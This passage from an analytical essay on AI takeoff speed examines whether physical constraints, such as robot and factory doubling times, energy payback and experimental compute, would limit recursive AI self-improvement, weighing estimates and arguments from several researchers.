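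They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and if it were also twice as productive per hour as the average person, it would earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But today's price spreads the cost of the factory over many years of production. If that is normally ten years, and the stock of robots has to double in one, each robot's share of the cost is ten times as large. To double the stock in five months, builders would also have to put up factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years. Even if the factory accounted for a robot's whole $100,000 price, spreading its cost over two years instead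 of ten would raise the price only to $500,000, close to the $480,000 a robot earns in two years. Allowing for these costs gives a doubling time of one to two years. They reduce this to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of today's price.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and they give the result as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. They mention solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, all of which have at times doubled about every two years. But each of these industries could draw on suppliers far larger than itself, while an industry that doubles as a whole has to double its suppliers too. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

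### What input-output tables add

Binder's calculation includes them. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. For example, it shows how many cents of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. The US government's latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses these tables to find the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. In symbols,

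x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the part that other industries use up in production, Dx replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible g.

In a made-up economy that produces only machines and electricity, making a dollar of machines a year takes 50 cents' worth of installed machines and 20 cents of electricity. Making a dollar of electricity a year takes $4 of installed machines, as a power station. Each dollar of yearly machine production therefore requires 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = $1.30 of installed machines. If nothing wears out, the stock can grow at a rate of 1/1.3, or 0.77 a year, and doubles in 11 months. With free electricity, it would double in four months.

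The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from Binder's growth rates for the real economy. Each row adds something to the row above it.

| Included in the calculation | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
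| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, although both calculations have the same most important assumption, that machines can do all the work.

Growth also depends on the cost of robots and computing. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. In the series' own figures, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, with plants running day and night. That slowdown is not negligible, although Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. An economy that doubles every 18 months is still growing extremely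 fast by any historical standard.

The calculation also describes an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent in the United States today, and construction would make up about 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent.

### Why electricity holds back the first doubling

Getting from today's mix to that one takes time. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model in which investors divert some of the existing economy's output to a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13 percent of GDP, and in about twelve if they divert only 0.1 percent. With an investment 130 times smaller, the automated sector needs only about seven extra doublings, which take about seven years at these growth rates.

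A more detailed model, which tracks 71 industries, gives similar times. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while the number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

Electricity supply grows slowly for two reasons. The economy already uses a lot of electricity, so planners can't double the supply just by redirecting a little investment from elsewhere. Power stations also need a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity they sell, as in the two-industry example. If the economy ran on solar power, the electricity industry would need about 1.6 years to generate as much power as it took to build the industry, including the power its suppliers used. The machine tool industry would need only about a month to make the machine tools used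 to build it.

Cheaper energy alone wouldn't make growth much faster, because other industries would soon become the limit. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how techniques that already exist or once did could speed up growth. Builders could leave out whatever serves only human workers, bring average plants up to the standard of the best, and make cheaper machines that don't last as long. With only the first of these changes, and plants running day and night on today's energy sources, the economy could double in about seven months. Making all its energy free would shorten that to five and a half months.

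### Flies, rats and thin solar panels

Robots should also become easier to make as manufacturers gain experience. Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The total approaches six years, so this is another case in which infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as little energy as a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 humanoids would take about 30 doublings, or just under six years on this schedule. The last three doublings would take less than a day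 each.

Davidson and Hadshar look at animals for a more realistic limit. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to start building complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their population can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats are stronger and more capable, and can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. If no doubling could take less than six weeks, the schedule above would take a little under eight years instead of six. Most of that time goes on the early, slow doublings, so whether the first one takes one year or five matters much more than whether robots can ever double as fast as fruit flies.

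A rat is a poor model of a robot industry, however, because it eats grain that took months to grow and already contains the proteins and sugars it needs. A robot industry has to start from ore and also reproduce its mines, smelters, chip factories and power lines. Algae are a closer comparison, since they build themselves from light, water and dissolved minerals, and the fastest double in a couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity for a factory or serve as building material. These organisms show that no general law prevents matter from copying itself quickly, but not that a whole industry can do so.

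Binder therefore looked for a limit in the energy needed to make things. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to generate the energy used in building it. If an economy depends on that source, its growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time. With a payback time of one year, roughly that of today's large solar installations, the economy would take at least eight months to double.

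Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, so most of the improvement would have to come from using less material. Binder designed a system with iron-air batteries, lightweight transmission lines and a solar panel that resembles agricultural plastic film and has to last only one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of lines, the system would pay back the energy used to make it in about ten days. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum to make, the payback time would be about three days.

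The factories that make the panels need energy too. Accounting for this and for production delays, Binder calculates a doubling time of about 16 days for the ten-day design. Nobody has built such a system. It uses a type of solar cell that isn't yet produced on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The calculation also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might well be harder to multiply because their supply chains are longer.

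### What could slow the doubling

By Binder's figures, factories that take one to two years to build lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to between 12 and 14. Most factories take that long, although Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days. Construction slows growth because materials on a building site aren't yet adding to production. In an economy that doubles every year, materials that sit there for two years could otherwise have helped to quadruple production. But the last materials arrive just before the factory opens, so the average wait is only about half the construction time.

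This is a good answer if averages are what matter, but a table of 400 industries can still obscure a single slow step, such as making the machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, because they make up a small part of the equipment needed, but has not studied the question in detail.

Raw materials other than oil seem a smaller problem. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even much costlier metals would barely slow growth. But building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching to nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 11 to 17 months, and solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to 18. Four hours of storage doesn't last through the night, so the real figure for solar would be higher. In both cases, growth would be much slower than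 the table's row for costlier energy suggests.

Governments could also forbid or restrict the build-out. Binder argues that a ban in one country would send the factories and profits to another, and that some government would eventually allow them. That may be right, but takeoff speed depends on how long it takes for a government to do so. Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting AI a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. In an economy that doubles every year, however, a three-year delay would reduce production on any given date to one eighth of what it would have been without the delay.

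The assumption of full automation is the hardest to defend. The economists Jones and Tonetti model gradual automation and find that growth accelerates very slowly. Even when machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people limit total output, much as the serial part of a computation limits its speedup in Amdahl's law. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks by then.

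That depends on what those tasks are. If the last tasks were like folding cloth or fitting parts by touch, four years of practice by millions of robots might be enough, but the input-output tables don't measure how long robots take to learn. Vasco Grilo makes a broader point in a comment on the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), writing that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

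## Whether AI progress as a whole depends on physical action

The supply of robots can limit takeoff speed only if AI needs robots to keep improving. Premise 1, that AI needs physical action for some of its further improvement, is clearly true for the robot arm but could be false for the research that makes AI more capable in general.

### Three loops, only one of which needs robots

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems devise better training methods, produce training data and find better ways to use finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI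 and robots make more chips, including mining the materials and building the factories.

The lags and the last column in the table come from a companion piece, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The last column is a guess at how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What delays each round | Time lag | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
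|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips | Many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

These chances apply to each loop by itself, after AI has taken over the work, and they ignore regulation. A loop accelerates if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the result. Past gains in software efficiency have met this condition in some fields but not others. Each doubling of effort brought 0.8 doublings of efficiency in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a common method of optimisation) and 1.4 in image recognition. For AI software as a whole, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so their 50 percent chance gives little indication of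 whether the loop would accelerate.

Only the third loop needs robots. The second also involves physical work, since someone has to test new chip technology on real hardware, but human technicians could do that. Forethought gives this need for physical testing as one reason to expect AI to take over chip research later than software research.

The software loop could run entirely on existing computers. Its product is code, and an AI company can test code by running it. The company can also use its records of how its own researchers work to train AI to do that work.

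By Ord's theorem, a fixed three-month lag would rule out infinite ability in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast. A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling per three-month training run. At a tenfold gain per run, it would take three years. According to Forethought, the first five tenfold gains would bring AI's learning efficiency up to a person's. The remaining seven are far more speculative.

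Forethought mentions an exception for training data that can come only from physical experiments. Producing this data would be among the slowest parts of the software loop, but Forethought thinks such data contributes little to progress. Several critics of the software loop think that data from the outside world, physical or not, contributes a lot.

### What an AI without a body still has to wait for

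A training run still takes time because its updates must happen one after another. A million one-second updates take nearly 12 days, however many chips share the work. Developers can look for methods that need fewer updates, and they can improve a finished model within days by changing its instructions and tools. Forethought cites an estimate that some improvements made after the main training run help as much as increasing training compute 5- to 30-fold.

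Experiments are probably the tighter limit. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone trains a model with it, and a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 researchers with a million AI copies but has no more chips than before. Each copy then gets at most a thousandth of the computing power that each researcher had for experiments, and less if some of those chips are needed to run the copies.

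Faster chips would ease this shortage, so it isn't a limit on physical action in the sense of premise 2. But faster chips, and more of them, come from the two slower loops. If research can't advance without these chips, the software loop can't advance until factories make them, so the physical world still limits its pace.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

With enough good researchers, a company might need fewer experiments, because they would choose and design them better. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for AI research. They write the research effort F that a company gets from computing power K and labour L as

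F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table keeps computing power at 1, sets γ to one half, and gives the research effort for different amounts of labour.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

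When σ is 0.5, this is Amdahl's law, with γ as the share that nobody can speed up. Even unlimited labour can then only double the research effort. Research effort has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that a software explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers alone could have set it off, which they find fairly implausible.

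They estimated σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee for each 1 percent fall in its price relative to wages. By that estimate, labour and computing power would be good substitutes.

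The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. The input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which depends on its research computing divided by the computing needed to train a leading model. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace these experiments at all.

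The estimates disagree because a unit of computing became cheaper while an experiment near the size of a leading model became more expensive, even relative to wages. Leading models grew faster than computing prices fell. In both estimates, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. A company that spends a larger share on something as its price falls is probably using it in place of other things, whereas a company that does so as the price rises probably can't replace it with other things.

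Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant, and they concede that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate depends heavily on how computing prices are calculated, and another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where extra labour can speed up research only up to a limit.

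How much a shortage of chips slows AI research depends a lot on how well small experiments predict large ones. A researcher who can learn the same thing from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small runs, they could ease the shortage without new chips, although nobody knows by how much.

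### Whether a mind can improve apart from its surroundings

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the idea of a mind that improves by itself. He argued that intelligence develops only together with a body and an environment. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus would learn to use the octopus's limbs, and pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Improving only the brain would then be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He concluded that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence".

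*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) mainly argues that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. For example, if a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, someone who starts out knowing nothing about it can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after seeing M heads and N tails. After 200 flips, the estimate is typically off by about three percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But cutting the error to 0.3 points takes about 100 times as many flips, so the experience required depends heavily on the accuracy required.

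MIRI also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed the best human play after three days of playing against itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. MIRI had also imagined a program that would practise on randomly generated bodies for three days and could then quickly learn to control others. The walking network that Ai and colleagues later trained comes close to this and is a better example. Chollet was probably right that a mind has to learn how to use its body, but for walking, at least, nearly all of that learning can happen in simulation.

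MIRI guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast, even without new physics or biology experiments. By Amdahl's law, this implies that everything except thinking takes only about 2 percent of research time, which is hard to believe of a field where people often wait days for an experiment to finish. But MIRI expected the researchers to switch to smaller experiments, so its guess depends on the kind of substitution that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

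Benthall (2015) argues more formally in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that self-improvement needs the outside world. He considers a system that predicts events by updating its beliefs according to Bayes' rule. It can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. But its calculations can at best be exact, and its hardware limits their speed. It also can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without data, and new data has to come from its environment.

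This correctly describes where self-modification must end, but it does not establish how far away that point is. Today's AI systems are nowhere near perfect at drawing conclusions from the data they have. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting better data as unknown, because it depends on the environment.

### Practice on real problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a similar argument about current language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is far better than people at everything, because it's impossible to get good at most things without practice.

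In his view, AI companies lack the data for such practice. Most writing about a task describes it or gives advice but doesn't record anyone doing it, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because it is the work itself. Reed argues that more efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist, and that simulation can't supply it either. For example, customers reveal what they want from a restaurant only when they choose where to eat.

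Automated researchers in a closed data centre would therefore improve their test scores without knowing whether they were improving real ability. On one programming benchmark that Reed cites, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted.

Much of the practice Reed has in mind doesn't require a body. An AI that sells software or negotiates a contract has to wait for people to respond, which can take as long as many physical experiments do, but it can do this work over the internet. So even if he is right, premise 1 could still be false.

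The best reply to Reed is that the software loop mainly needs the skills he exempts. AI could keep improving at programming and at much of AI research without learning to run a restaurant. If it also found a way to learn from far less experience, it could later pick up the other skills quickly. Reed answers that automated researchers couldn't recognise a better learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because they could test methods on existing problems whose answers they had held back. But a method might do well on those problems and badly on unfamiliar work, as OpenAI's block-turning policies did well in simulation and badly on the real robot hand.

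The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects practical experience to speed up AI progress. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) compares using today's models to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then handing written notes to the next student. He thinks models can't learn a job this way, just as nobody would learn the saxophone. He repeated the comparison in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

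Continual learning would let a model keep improving as it works. Copies of the model could then do every kind of job and pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning all those jobs at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen without further progress in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office jobs as easily and quickly as people do.

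Copies of a model would repeat much of each other's experience, as would robots in a large fleet. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that the millionth AI consultant would come across much that the other 999,999 had missed. He also thinks robotics is limited more by algorithms than by hardware or data, because people can learn to do useful work with remotely controlled robots after very little training. This is good evidence that existing hardware can do more than robots now do with it. It is weaker evidence about how much experience a learner needs, because the people controlling the robots have used their own hands for decades.

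Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers could invent continual learning while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. But inventors often build things with abilities they lack themselves, as aircraft designers do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that today's models could have a transformational impact even without continual learning, because people would find ways around their limitations. That may well be true, but it concerns AI's effects more than how fast its abilities grow.

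### Obstacles outside the AI system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for slow progress in their essay and newsletter, both called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people use it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI system. AI therefore can't overcome those limits by improving its own design, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

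Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as one example. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and in turn better software. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess within hours through a similar loop, but the process took over two decades for cars because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and that "now AI needs to learn by doing".

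The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, gives a good reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently those systems learned. Future AI may need much less data. The paper also points out that AI companies use their own latest models almost immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would barely affect the software loop.

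Teenagers have learned a great deal before their first driving lesson, so the point about them is only partly convincing. They also don't have to prove that they will be safe drivers. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving system has a lower rate would take about 250 million miles without a death, twice as far as Waymo's cars had driven by September 2025. More efficient learning doesn't shorten that test, although less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner.

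The point about AI companies is much stronger, because they can try a new model on their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of progress in AI methods isn't directly relevant to their argument about impacts. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly, which is compatible with a fast takeoff in ability.

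### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI already contributes to the software loop, but the measured gains are modest. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 percent, which would save less than a day on a three-month run. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

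Such a finding is very weak evidence about physical limits. If AI does 40 percent of the research work five times as fast and people do the rest at the same speed as before, the research as a whole goes only about 1.5 times as fast, even if none of the work is physical. The other 60 percent might be meetings, decisions or waiting for experiments to finish on busy chips.

A large acceleration would be more informative. If the same research became ten times as fast, then by Amdahl's law at most a tenth of the original time was spent on work that AI can't speed up, physical or otherwise.

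### When part of the research is physical

Some AI research includes physical steps, such as making and testing a new chip. The table applies Amdahl's law to research in which these steps take 5, 20 or 50 percent of the time and don't get faster.

| Physical share of the time | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling | Least time for ten years of progress |
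|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 | 6 months |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 2 years |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 5 years |

A ceiling of 20 still allows ten years of progress in six months, which would be extremely fast.

These ceilings assume that all of the research must wait for the physical steps. If a company has 20 equally long projects and only one is physical, the physical share is also 5 percent, but the other 19 can go a thousand times as fast without waiting for it. The ceiling of 20 then applies only to finishing all 20 projects. The limit on AI progress therefore depends much less on the average share of physical work than on whether software research keeps needing results from the physical projects.

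AI progress may depend more on physical action as time goes on. Forethought expects developers to pursue the improvements with the shortest lags first, then turn to slower ones as these run out. In one of its scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and further gains then require better chips and more factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to design chips and build factories much faster. In the first scenario, the doubling times of robots and power stations would eventually limit AI progress, even if it had required no robots up to that point.
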